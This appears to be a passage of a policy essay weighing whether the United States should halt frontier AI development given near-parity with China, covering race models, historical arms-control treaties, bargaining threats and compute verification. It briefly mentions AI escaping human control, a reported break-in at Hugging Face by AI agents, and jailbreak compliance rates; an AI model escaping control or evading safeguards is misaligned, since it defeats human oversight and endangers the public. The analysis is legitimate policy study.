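Parity has most clearly affected what a unilateral halt could achieve. Lifland thinks researchers need many years, not one or two, to learn how to make superintelligent AI safe, and that the American lead is far too short for this. He therefore wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing.

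## Would being overtaken be worse than carrying on?

Lifland would resume development rather than lose to China, which is a mild form of the third premise, that falling behind would be worse than the risks of carrying on. Bessent holds a much stronger form. In June 2026 he told the Economic Club of New York that the "biggest risk" of AI was China surpassing the United States, according to an article posted by the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026).

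### The case for staying ahead

The fullest case for this view is in a policy paper Anthropic published in May 2026, which describes two versions of 2028. In the first, Washington has enforced its chip controls and curbed distillation, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. Democracies use that time to write the rules for AI and repair weaknesses in their software, and their advantage deters aggression. In the second, Washington has done little and Chinese models are only a few months behind. Beijing deploys them faster than its rivals do, Chinese military hackers get further into American infrastructure, and Huawei and Alibaba run cheap data centres in much of the world.

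Anthropic worries most about repression. Authoritarian governments have always needed large numbers of people to watch and punish everyone else, and AI could do that work instead. Anthropic also expects AI to change the military balance quickly, because a government could deploy a new targeting or drone-coordination ability within weeks. If a Chinese laboratory had built Mythos Preview first, Beijing would have had the first system that finds software flaws and combines them into attacks. Better AI would also speed up research on chips, biotechnology and materials, so a lead in AI could spread to other technologies.

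The second scenario is close to the situation in 2026, when Chinese models were already about half a year behind. The paper mentions that China might overtake the United States, but it describes only near-parity in detail. If near-parity is already dangerous, carrying on at today's gap does not remove the danger. The paper therefore supports widening the lead more than it supports keeping it.

Others think a country that lost its lead could never regain it. In the Washington Post column *The AI danger that matters most?*, Thiessen (2026) quotes Chris Brose, president of the weapons company Anduril. Brose argues that if the Soviet Union had pulled ahead in missiles, the United States could have caught up by building more of them. But AI helps to build better AI, so the country with the best models would improve faster and its rival might never catch up. Anduril sells AI-driven weapons and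 would lose business in a slowdown, though that doesn't make the argument wrong.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the extreme form of such a lead a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to achieve "complete world domination". Anthropic does not go that far and expects a contest with no finish line. Coming second in such a contest is less terrible because a country that falls behind can still recover.

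### Could a few months' lead become dominance?

The claim that the United States must race for a decisive advantage combines several others, as Mateusz pointed out in a 2025 post for the research group Convergence Analysis. It assumes that AI could confer such an advantage, that American dominance would be good, that the United States can build the AI soon enough to justify the effort, and that trying is its best course even after China reacts. People who argue about the race usually debate only the last claim and take the others for granted.

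Mateusz doubts that being much stronger is enough for a country to get its way. The United States failed in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, although it was far more powerful than its opponents. He is arguing against American hopes of dominance, but the point applies equally to fears of Chinese dominance. If China led in AI by a few months, it would still face a rich, nuclear-armed United States.

Bauschard asks what a country would be leading in, since it can be ahead in mathematics but behind in cyber defence or robotics. A lead matters if it lets the country do something its rival can't counter. Drones also need minerals, factories and trained units, which AI models don't supply. This last point may help the other side, though, because China has the larger industrial base. Amodei argued in January 2025 that China might take a commanding lead even if its AI only matched that of the US, since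 it could put more talent and money into military uses.

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding disputes this in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He says China is slower than the United States to spread new technology through its economy. Chinese businesses, for example, use cloud computing at half the American rate. He studied more than ten general-purpose technologies and found that they took decades to affect national power. Electricity changed armies gradually, mostly through communications, transport and logistics rather than dramatic new weapons.

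A reader commented on Ding's article that it hardly considers whether AI could improve itself. This is the best objection to the historical argument, because earlier technologies such as electricity did not improve themselves. Ding does discuss an OpenAI experiment in which AI wrote all the code for a product, and notes that for a time the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up its mistakes. But he wrote in May, before the acceleration that Amodei says began in the summer.

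Goldstein and Salib think that the first increments of a lead in AI are worth the least. In their example, a country whose AI is 5 per cent better than its rival's becomes 5 per cent more likely to win a war, while one whose AI is 10 per cent better becomes 20 per cent more likely to win. But a small lead in time could become a large lead in capability if AI began to improve itself quickly.

Nuclear weapons might limit even a large AI advantage. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports fears that AI could find submarines and mobile missile launchers, or create an impenetrable missile defence. It also cites the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could defeat such systems even if superintelligent AI had designed them. Nobody can test either claim yet. A six-month lead seems unlikely to bring dominance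 while AI progress is steady, but the fear of dominance is much more reasonable if progress becomes explosive.

### Winning with AI that nobody controls

Explosive progress would also make it harder to keep control of AI. Rendall and colleagues name three dangers of a race: being overtaken, starting a war, and losing control of AI altogether. Losing control would make winning worthless. A race makes that outcome more likely because it leaves less time for safety research and makes it harder to cooperate on that research.

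Bauschard sees a contradiction in Amodei's position. When Amodei writes about AI in general, he fears it will escape human control, but when he writes about China, he assumes AI will obey Beijing. The criticism is only partly fair, because Amodei warns of both outcomes in the passage Bauschard quotes. He says Chinese projects would run the very risks that American companies try to prevent, and that if they avoided those risks, China could dominate democracies militarily.

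Amodei's case for carrying on also depends on American AI being safer than Chinese AI. Anthropic offers some evidence that it is. As of 2025, only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results. CAISI found that when testers used a common trick to get around safeguards, a version of DeepSeek-R1 complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models. But helping malicious users is a different problem from AI escaping control, and the best-known loss of control so far, the break-in at Hugging Face, involved American AI agents.

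A country with a lead in AI could use the extra time to work on safety, if it were willing to. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, argued in 2024 that the United States should race ahead and then use part of its lead to work on alignment. Rendall and colleagues reply that this relies on China not attacking first and on the US government caring enough about safety to slow down. They see little sign that the Trump administration does. They add that an American monopoly on superintelligent AI could empower a dictator at home, so the fear of lasting tyranny applies to an American win as well as a Chinese one.

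Anthropic agrees that a close race discourages caution, and concludes that a large American lead would be safer. Ding is not convinced, and cites a mathematical model of AI races in which adding competitors sometimes makes the outcome safer. The disagreement matters little in deciding whether to halt today, because the United States does not have a large lead to protect.

### What might the losing side do?

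A country that expects to lose may prefer a war now to a war later. Goldstein and Salib warn that the mere expectation of a sudden advance could start a conflict, and that the country that made it would be tempted to use it before its rival caught up. Bauschard cites a 2025 FP Analytics report warning that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI development if it thought American companies were close to human-level AI.

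Rendall and colleagues are less sure. They say leaders may dismiss superintelligent AI as science fiction and cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme, and they find it hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear power over something that looks harmless. But they also note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and they think an attack would be more likely if one side's AI were visibly improving itself.

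Anthropic answers that an overwhelming lead deters aggression. That may be true once a country has such a lead, but the danger comes earlier, while its rival can still act to prevent it. The risk of attack is therefore a stronger objection to Anthropic's first scenario than to staying roughly level. It is also an objection to a unilateral halt, because if the United States stopped and China pulled ahead, the United States might be the one to attack. However, it would have the safer option of resuming development.

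### Weighing the two losses

Gan also offers a way to compare these dangers. Suppose that a country values survival without control over powerful AI at *Y*, and values control at an additional *Z*. If both countries race, the country expects a share *χ* of the control and the chance of catastrophe is *p*₂. If it stands still while its rival advances, it gets no control and the chance is *p*₁. Racing costs *c* and waiting costs *d*. Carrying on is then worth

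(1 − *p*₂)(*Y* + *χZ*) − *c*,

and standing still is worth

(1 − *p*₁)*Y* − *d*.

Standing still is better when

(*p*₂ − *p*₁)*Y* + (*c* − *d*) > (1 − *p*₂)*χZ*.

The left side is the benefit of the lower catastrophe risk plus the money saved, and the right side is the expected loss from coming second.

In Gan's example, *Y* is 1, *Z* is 4 and each country expects half of the control. The chance of catastrophe is 40 per cent if both race and 20 per cent if only the rival advances, and stopping saves 0.6 in development costs. The gain from stopping is 0.8 and the gain from carrying on is 1.2, so the country should carry on. If the risk from a race were above 53 per cent and nothing else changed, it should stop. Most of the gain from stopping is the saved development cost, which seems odd in a decision about survival. Without that saving, the country should stop only if the risk from a race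 were above 73 per cent.

Gan says no evidence guides the choice of *Y* and *Z*. The table leaves out the costs, keeps the equal shares of control, and shows how valuable control can be before carrying on becomes the better choice.

| Catastrophe risk if both race | Risk if only China advances | A halt is better if control is worth less than |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 0.11 × survival |
| 20% | 10% | 0.25 × survival |
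| 40% | 20% | 0.67 × survival |
| 80% | 40% | 4 × survival |
| 40% | 35% | 0.17 × survival |
| 40% | 45% | never better |

For someone who thinks surviving in control would be twice as good as surviving in second place, *Z* equals *Y*, and a halt is better only in the fourth row. The Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which Rendall and colleagues discuss, amounts to setting *Y* at zero, in which case a halt is never better, however dangerous the race is.

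The last two rows show the strongest argument for carrying on, which doesn't depend on valuing control very highly. If careless Chinese projects cause most of the danger, an American halt removes little of it. But a halt would increase the danger only if American development would have reduced the danger from Chinese AI. A careful American project does not by itself stop a careless Chinese one from causing a disaster. The United States would have to build sufficiently powerful AI first, then use it to protect the world from China's AI or to stop the Chinese programme.

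The formula also treats standing still as permanent, whereas a real halt could end before China had built a commanding lead.

### What happens in Gan's simulation

Gan also simulated a temporary halt in the fuller model, which ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. The chance of catastrophe is 80 per cent when both race. It falls to 29 per cent when only the leader stops for 12 months and continues its safety research, and to 27 per cent when both stop for 12 months.

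The leader can get almost all the benefit of a 12-month mutual halt by stopping alone, because its own AI causes 67 of the 80 percentage points of danger in the race. The halt cuts those 67 points to 19, while the danger from the follower's AI falls only from 13 points to 10.

The leader is not overtaken in this case, because the halt lasts exactly as long as Gan's assumed catch-up time. If the catch-up time were shorter, China would be ahead before the halt ended.

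The result also depends on what the leader does during the pause. The simulation assumes that a year of safety research at the normal rate cuts the danger at every later stage by almost two-thirds. If the leader stops for a year but uses all its compute to serve customers, the simulated chance of catastrophe is 71 per cent.

The most important assumption is that the danger from both countries ends when the first of them reaches the finish, perhaps because the winner intervenes to make the other's AI safe. Gan also ran the simulation without it, so that each country's AI remains dangerous until that country finishes:

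| Policy | Catastrophe risk if the first arrival ends the danger | Catastrophe risk if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80% | 99% |
| Leader halts for 12 months and does safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Leader halts for 12 months and serves customers | 71% | 96% |
| Leader slows down to keep its monthly risk under a ceiling | 97% | 99% |
| Both halt for 24 months | 7% | 79% |

In the last column, where the winner can't end the danger from its rival's AI, stopping alone still helps, but only by five points, and racing is almost certain to end in catastrophe. Gan's best result for a unilateral halt depends on assuming that the winner can end that danger. This comes close to assuming a decisive advantage, an idea that supporters of racing often use and their critics often doubt.

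The risk ceiling partly supports the case against slowing down. It reduces the danger from the leader's own AI, but it slows the leader most in the final stages, when AI is most dangerous. The follower, which has done less safety research, then catches up and the total risk rises, so a badly timed slowdown can be worse than no slowdown.

All these figures start from a guess by the AI Futures Project that full-speed development in the leading country alone would carry a 75 per cent risk. Gan also tried 25 per cent, which makes the risk from a race 28 per cent. With the values of *Y* and *Z* from the earlier example, a leader facing an 80 per cent risk should keep waiting even while its rival advances, but one facing a 28 per cent risk should start developing again. So the size of the risk can reverse the answer even if nothing about China changes.

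The follower's safety work can matter as much as the leader's. In the scenario where the first arrival does not end the danger, a 12-month unilateral halt reduces the risk from 94 per cent to 62 per cent if the follower learns about safety as fast as the leader normally does. The risk falls to 47 per cent if the follower instead keeps its slower programme but adopts half of what the leader learns. Rendall and colleagues point to a precedent from the Cold War, when the United States gave the Soviet Union information about the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. If the United States halted alone, it would have a similar reason to give its safety research to China.

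## Do near-equals find it easier to agree to stop?

The United States and China will agree to a mutual halt only if both governments prefer stopping to continuing. The footrace that Goldstein and Salib describe suggests why a clear leader would refuse. A clear follower also has reason to refuse, because a halt might keep it in second place for good. Two nearly level countries can stop without either losing its rank.

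Near-equals may instead find it harder to agree, because each can believe it is close to winning. A dominant country can also offer its rival more for signing and threaten it with worse for refusing. Bessent credits America's lead for Beijing's interest in guardrails. Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (2026) pointed to China's gains in models, research citations and robotics, and suggested that countries rarely agree to slow down when they are doing so well. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* argues that the smaller the gap, the more easily China could use its own AI to threaten the United States.

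### When would both sides sign?

The earlier formula for the race can include a bargain. The leader wins with probability *p*, the winner gains *W* and the loser loses *L*. Suppose that an agreement can favour the leader by an amount *s*, for example by giving it a higher limit, and that this costs the follower the same amount. Both countries then prefer the agreement to the race if

*pW* − (1 − *p*)*L* < *s* < *pL* − (1 − *p*)*W*.

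If losing is worse than winning is good, some value of *s* meets this condition whatever the leader's chances. The table assumes losing is three times as bad as winning is good.

| Leader's chance of winning | Least the leader will accept | Most the follower will concede |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1.0 × *W* | 1.0 × *W* |
| 75% | 0 | 2.0 × *W* |
| 90% | 0.6 × *W* | 2.6 × *W* |

An equal freeze, in which *s* is zero, is acceptable to both countries when they are evenly matched. But if one country has a 90 per cent chance of winning, it wants better terms, so the deal has to favour it.

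According to the formula, a follower that is far behind should accept quite bad terms. But real governments may refuse them out of pride, or because they fear the leader will use its advantage to demand more later.

The formula also assumes the two sides agree about who is likely to win. If each thinks it has a 75 per cent chance of winning, no terms satisfy both unless losing is more than three times as bad as winning is good. This shared overconfidence is a particular risk between near-equals, because a country far behind is unlikely to expect to win.

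Even a deal that would benefit both countries may not happen. Gan finds that mutual restraint leaves both better off, but that mutual racing is also an equilibrium, because each country's best choice is to carry on if it expects the other to. Gan cites earlier research by Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane, who found that rivals cooperate more easily when they share a large stake and there are few of them. A close race between two countries may meet both conditions and still leave each waiting for the other to stop first.

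### The Baruch Plan, 1946

The United States offered to give up its nuclear monopoly less than a year after Hiroshima. The financier Bernard Baruch presented the plan to the United Nations on June 14, 1946. Under it, an international authority would control dangerous nuclear work everywhere, including uranium mines and reactors. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) note in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that many such proposals started from the dual nature of nuclear energy. A ban on bombs alone would have left in place civilian plants that could make bomb material.

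The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about who should act first. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* explains that the Americans would reduce their arsenal in stages, each one following a further step in international control. The Soviet Union wanted the bomb banned before serious negotiations began, and said that the United States could otherwise use its monopoly to coerce everyone else. Neither side changed its position in six months, and the Soviet Union abstained when the UN's atomic energy commission voted at the end of December.

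The outcome fits the claim that a country clearly in second place will not agree to stay there. Even after the United States had given up its last bomb, its scientists would have known how to build another, while inspectors would have kept Soviet scientists from learning how.

But the gap was only one of several obstacles. Baruch insisted that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for a violation, and the Soviet Union would not give up its veto. An earlier American proposal, the Acheson–Lilienthal report, had relied on openness and cooperation instead of immediate punishment, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. Stalin's government was also deeply secretive and would probably have resisted foreign inspectors on any terms.

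Moscow also had an alternative, since Stalin had ordered an all-out bomb programme in August 1945. His diplomats, though, showed little interest in the subject. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* records that atomic energy came last on a long agenda when the foreign ministers met that December. Soviet physicists started their first reactor less than a week before the vote in 1946, and tested a bomb in 1949.

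Other countries later accepted the lower rank that Moscow had refused. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes how the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, recognised five nuclear powers and almost every other country promised never to build the bomb. Most of those countries could not realistically have matched the superpowers, and they received help with civilian nuclear power in return for their promise. A deal therefore doesn't require all the parties to be nearly equal, though near-equality may matter more between the two strongest countries, which must then persuade the rest.

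*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites Boudreaux and colleagues, who contrast the Baruch Plan's failure with that treaty's relative success. They think a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share an understanding of what stability would mean.

### The Washington Naval Treaty, 1922

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were building battleships that none of them much wanted to pay for. In November 1921, Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes opened a conference in Washington by offering to scrap 30 American capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers), many of them unfinished. The treaty signed in February 1922 set the following limits.

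| Country | Capital ship tonnage | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 5 |
| Britain | 525,000 | 5 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 3 |
| France | 175,000 | 1.67 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 1.67 |

Britain and the United States were near-equals and agreed to equal navies, as the parity argument predicts. But they were equal only in ships. The United States had the money and shipyards to outbuild everyone, while Britain was heavily in debt. Britain therefore gave up first place partly to avoid being overtaken. The American threat was also weaker than it looked, because Congress was reluctant to pay for the ships.

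Japan accepted a limit of 60 per cent of the American one, though its navy had wanted 70. American codebreakers were reading the Japanese delegation's telegrams and knew Tokyo would give way. Japan's navy was taking almost a third of the national budget. The country's chief delegate, Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, believed a race against American industry would leave Japan further behind than the treaty would.

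In return for Japan accepting a lower number, the three powers also agreed not to build new fortifications on many of their Pacific islands, including the Philippines and Guam. Without strong bases there, the American fleet would have struggled to fight near Japan, so Japan could be the strongest power in its own waters even with a smaller navy.

The agreement on battleships lasted until the end of 1936. Japan asked for equal limits in 1934, did not get them, and gave the two years' notice that the treaty required. The ratio had angered many Japanese officers from the start, which supports the view that a follower will not stay in second place forever. But by then Japan had also seized Manchuria and left the League of Nations, and opponents of naval limits had gained control of its navy. A government so intent on expansion might have left the treaty even if it had set equal limits.

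### SALT I, 1972

In January 1964 President Johnson proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union freeze their strategic nuclear forces. The Americans were far ahead in long-range missiles, and Moscow refused. By the time talks began in November 1969, the Soviet Union had nearly as many land-based missiles as the United States. In May 1972 the two countries signed a treaty limiting missile defences and a five-year agreement that froze the number of missile launchers.

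This is the best historical evidence for the parity argument, because the same two governments considered a similar idea before and after the gap had closed. The terms were not numerically equal, though:

| Strategic forces in 1972 | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based missile launchers | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine missile launchers | 656 | 740 |
| Long-range bombers (no limit) | about 450 | about 150 |
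| Warheads (no limit) | about 5,700 | about 2,500 |

The United States accepted fewer launchers because it had more bombers and had learned to put several warheads on one missile. It was not planning to build more launchers during those five years, so it gave up little by agreeing to a freeze. Each side could think it had done well, since the two arsenals had different strengths.

Other factors besides parity helped the United States and the Soviet Union reach agreement. Each could count the other's missile silos by satellite, without inspectors on the ground, and both wanted to avoid the cost of large missile defences. The Soviet Union had fought border clashes with China in 1969, and Nixon visited Beijing three months before he signed the agreements in Moscow. Both events gave Soviet leaders another reason to improve relations with Washington.

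Fear can also lead unequal rivals to reach agreements. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* attributes the start of nuclear arms control to the Cuban Missile Crisis, which convinced leaders that they had to do more to prevent a catastrophe. The United States and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere in 1963, when the Americans still had several times as many warheads.

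Congress approved the 1972 launcher freeze but asked that future treaties not leave the United States with lower limits than the Soviet Union. SALT II, signed in 1979, set the same overall limit for both. A deal that experts consider balanced may still lack domestic support if the other country's limit is visibly higher.

ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War*, from a group that campaigns for limits on AI, argues that the SALT agreements did little to cut arsenals but prepared the way for later treaties that did. A Chinese counterpart quoted in Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* took a less favorable view of Soviet–American nuclear coordination when the writer mentioned it, replying, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

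### Which way is the gap moving?

The cases suggest that a follower considers where the race is heading as well as the current gap. The Soviet Union refused a freeze in 1946 and 1964, when it expected to catch up, while Japan agreed to one in 1922, when it expected to fall further behind. Three cases that differed in so many other ways cannot prove a rule, but the pattern makes sense because a freeze is worth most to a country whose position is about to get worse.

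China's interest in a halt is hard to judge. In July 2026 its models were gaining on American ones, which gave Beijing a reason to put off a halt. By November the gap had widened, and forecasters expected it to keep growing. If Chinese leaders believe those forecasts, they have more reason to want a halt now than they had in the summer. If they expect Chinese chip factories to close the gap in the 2030s, they have reason to refuse a long halt but might accept a short one.

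The same trend has the opposite effect on Washington, because a leader that is pulling ahead has less reason to stop. Vagle (2026), in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, thinks that Americans who fear losing to China if they slow down have misread Beijing's capabilities. The title refers to the late 1950s, when American politicians warned of a Soviet missile lead that did not exist. If Vagle is right, the United States can slow down without losing to China, but it is also less like the near-equal that Goldstein and Salib describe.

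How dangerous each government thinks AI is may matter as much as the gap, since a government that expected the race to kill everyone would hardly object to stopping while behind. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) assumes an American lead of about seven months and says that the incentives to sign may be sensitive to the size of that lead. It also assumes that governments that believe more strongly in large-scale risk would care less about sovereignty and even about how well they could verify the deal.

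### What would count as an equal freeze?

The United States and China have similarly capable models but very different amounts of compute. They could therefore agree to freeze development on equal terms and still disagree about whether to measure equality by model capability or by compute.

| What the countries would freeze | Why China might object | Why the United States might object |
|---|---|---|
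| Each country's best models | China stays about half a year behind | It gives up the chance to turn its chips into a larger lead |
| Capability, at a level both may reach | China has far fewer chips to run the models on | It gives up its lead in models |
| The size of new training runs | Better American models stay in use | More chips no longer help it to train better models |
| The number of AI chips | The American advantage of seven or nine to one becomes permanent | Its chip companies lose sales |

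The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets the same training limit for everyone. It would ban any new training run above 10²⁴ operations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek used for R1, and would require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues list the loss of America's technological lead among the drawbacks.

Yet the limit would not immediately make the two countries equal. The draft preserves access to current AI that is considered safe, so American companies could keep using models that Chinese companies would no longer be allowed to match, and could run many more copies of them. A six-month lag may seem small for everyday questions, but the gap was large in the hacking tests of Kimi K3, and a permanent freeze might preserve it.

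In 1921 the diplomats had a similar argument about what to count. Hughes wanted to base the limits on existing strength, and he listed the new Japanese battleship *Mutsu* for scrapping because he considered it unfinished. Japan insisted that the ship was complete and kept it, and the Americans and British got extra ships in return. In AI, negotiators would have to decide how to count unreleased models and half-built data centres, of which the United States probably has more.

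Trading one advantage for another might help. China could accept the United States having more chips if Chinese laboratories could catch up with American models before the freeze began, or if Chinese companies could use those models. Both governments might then face the complaint Congress made after SALT I, that the other side had been given more favorable limits.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) imagines a deal without parity. In its scenario, the United States has about 80 per cent of the world's AI chips and a system that can do almost any remote job. China fears that the system will rapidly improve itself and threatens war. To avoid war, the United States agrees to slow down and let China verify that it has done so, with most of the monitoring taking place on American soil. China might also get access to older American models or a share of the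 economic gains. The scenario is fiction, but it shows that a country behind in AI can bargain with other leverage, such as a military threat.

Parity affects the need for an agreement more clearly than the chance of getting one. As Barnett and Scher argue, a pause has to include China if the American lead is small. They also suggest that the US government might find it politically easier to make other countries halt first. Making them do so would take a good deal of pressure.

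### Throttling in exchange for pacing

Goldstein and Salib proposed a friendly solution, a joint laboratory, in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (2025). By October 2026, in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), they were also recommending a threat. They argue that China will not agree to a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so Washington should be ready to threaten to throttle China if it refuses a mutual deal. China would escape the restrictions by slowing down alongside the United States.

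Throttling could mean cutting off chips, chipmaking tools and rented compute, or restricting trade more broadly. Hughes did something similar in 1921, when the prospect of racing American shipyards made a limit attractive to Japan. The idea is also consistent with part of Bessent's view, since near-parity alone might not bring Beijing to an agreement.

The recent history of trade threats is discouraging. Brookings' *Three potential pathways for US-China relations under Trump* recounts how Trump raised tariffs on China to as much as 140 per cent in 2025. China retaliated, and Trump changed course. That autumn, American farmers were missing out on billions of dollars of soybean sales, according to Reuters figures quoted in ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans*. Semafor's *Why the US may have to sue for economic peace with China* concluded that Washington was losing "escalation dominance", the ability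 to force a rival to back down by raising the stakes. The article also predicted that the two countries would cooperate in some areas because they had become so evenly matched. Parity in trade might therefore encourage a bargain but make it harder for either side to dictate the terms.

Economic threats may also become less effective over time. Asia Society's *Can the United States and China Find a New Equilibrium on Trade* says that both governments recognise how much harm they can do each other, which encourages each to reduce its dependence on the other. China has already discouraged its companies from buying Nvidia chips. A threat to stop selling chips works poorly if the buyer is trying to do without them, although Chinese laboratories are still short of compute and smugglers still find plenty of customers.

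Beijing might also doubt that Washington would carry out the threat. Just Security's *U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack* (2026) reported that the Trump administration avoided new export controls and sanctions over Chinese cyberespionage in 2025 for fear of upsetting a trade truce. The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (2025) complained that the administration had agreed to sell China chips for little in return. The November 2026 rule on rented chips suggests that Washington has become more willing to act, but a single rule isn't enough to give it a reputation for carrying out its threats.

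If throttling slowed China badly, the United States would be more confident of winning and so less willing to stop on equal terms. With the numbers used earlier, raising the American chance of victory from 50 to 90 per cent makes an equal freeze unacceptable to Washington. Throttling therefore works best if Washington threatens it but never has to do it.

China would also need to believe that signing would bring relief from chip controls. Many American supporters of the controls want to keep them regardless of what China does about pacing. Singer (2026), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, argues that Washington should reject any deal that eases chip controls in return for Chinese safety commitments. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, also want to keep export controls out of the talks, which they think should remain a modest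 exchange of technical practices. Their approach keeps safety separate from trade disputes, but it also rules out the main concession that Goldstein and Salib want the United States to offer.

In December, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* described Washington as still choosing between using its technology controls to bargain and enforcing them strictly, and predicted that Washington would settle somewhere in between. That compromise may be the worst choice for Goldstein and Salib's plan, because half-enforced controls would put little pressure on China, and controls that Washington never offered to lift would give China no reason to sign.

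## Could a halt between near-equals be checked, and would it last?

After signing a halt, each government would still fear that the other was training models in secret. Arms-control specialists call a secret advance of this kind a breakout, and the response window is the time a country has to detect one and respond before it becomes decisive. Inspections don't have to catch every violation, but they must make cheating look not worth the risk, which gets harder as the response window gets shorter.

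### What inspectors would look for

Inspectors would check that known data centres were being used only as their owners had declared. They would also look for undeclared AI chips.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues starts with chips, because frontier training needs thousands of them and only a few factories make them. Governments would trace existing chips through sales records, electricity use, surprise inspections and whistleblowers, and would track new ones from the factory. Nobody could keep more than 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000, outside a monitored facility. By a rough calculation, 16 H100s running at half their peak speed would need at least two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, the threshold at which the treaty bans training runs.

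Some of these checks could begin at once, while others need new hardware:

| Method | What it would reveal | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors count chips and install cameras | Whether declared chips leave a data centre | Ready, if governments grant access |
| Inspectors work inside AI companies | Banned training or research | Ready, if governments grant access |
| Chips report their own location | Smuggled or missing chips | In early use, but not secure against a state |
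| Slow links between groups of chips | Nothing, but they make large training runs impractical | Needs minor changes to existing equipment |
| Secure processors beside each chip | What the chip is computing | Perhaps two years of development |
| Re-running samples of work in a trusted data centre | Whether a company's logs are true | Needs a data centre that both countries trust |

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, the source of most of the estimates, describes how a chip can prove roughly where it is by answering signals from servers around the world, since a distant chip takes longer to reply. But anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could fake the answer. Nvidia's tracking tool already covers 100,000 chips, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). It is accurate to about 20 miles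 at best, which is enough to show that a chip has moved from Malaysia to China but not to show which of two neighbouring buildings it is in.

It is harder to tell what a chip is doing, because the same hardware can serve a model to customers or train a new one. One solution is to divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow links between groups. The slow links can carry text to and from customers but not the much larger flow of data that a big training run needs.

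*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) estimates that governments could verify rules for data centres within a few years with a serious effort. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* reports that researchers are developing pilot systems to prove claims such as that a set of chips is only running models, not training them. None is ready for a treaty. David (in Somerville) concludes in *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026) that a training pause today would probably mean shutting data centres down, and that the new tools would let them reopen. Better technology would therefore make a halt less disruptive, because existing models could stay in use.

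Choussat and Khoja (2026), in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, think human inspectors could check compliance without new technology. The US and China would each place inspectors inside the other's AI companies, with read-only access to messages, code, work logs and records of chip use. Many companies already record their employees' screens and save the logs of every experiment. Inspectors could use these records to check even detailed rules, such as a ban on AI systems doing AI research by themselves.

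A complete halt should be easier to check than a cap on research, because any large training run would be a violation. To enforce a cap, inspectors have to decide which work counts as research and add up the compute it uses. Larsen and Dean, who proposed the 15 per cent cap, say that company logs alone would not be reliable enough to verify a slowdown. They think auditors could limit the error to about 6 per cent with further measures. If that means 6 per cent of a company's total compute, a company that reported using 15 per cent of its compute on research could be using 21 per cent.

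### Three designs for an agreement

The draft treaty would stop development until it was safe to continue, which might take decades. It would also ban research on better training methods, because a limit on operations weakens as methods improve. Scher and colleagues estimate that the computing needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, in a little over four years an unmonitored run of 10²² operations could produce a model as good as one that takes 10²⁴ today. A single discovery can match years of ordinary progress. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed about sevenfold. Inspectors would interview researchers to enforce the ban. This is conceivable because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

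AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a different design, called Plan A, and presents it as a story. The United States and China make a deal in 2029, and everyone stops training new models while the two countries set up inspections. Development then resumes under a shared limit on capability, with all AI research made public. In 2035, when AI is at the level of top human experts, the two countries pause again and spend about five years learning how to make more capable AI safe.

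Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains how the two countries would move nearly all their chips into data centres that the other country's auditors can inspect. The AI Futures Project expects that 98.5 per cent of existing chips would be found, and calculates that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

The 98.5 per cent figure looks optimistic for China. If smugglers have brought in about 660,000 H100-equivalents, and these are a third of China's AI compute, 1.5 per cent of the total is about 30,000. Outside estimates are far less precise than that, since the top of Epoch AI's range for the smuggled chips alone is more than five times the bottom, though inspectors with access to Chinese data centres would know far more. Thirty thousand H100s could also pass the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about a day, so a hidden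 stock could break the treaty even if it were far too small to win a race.

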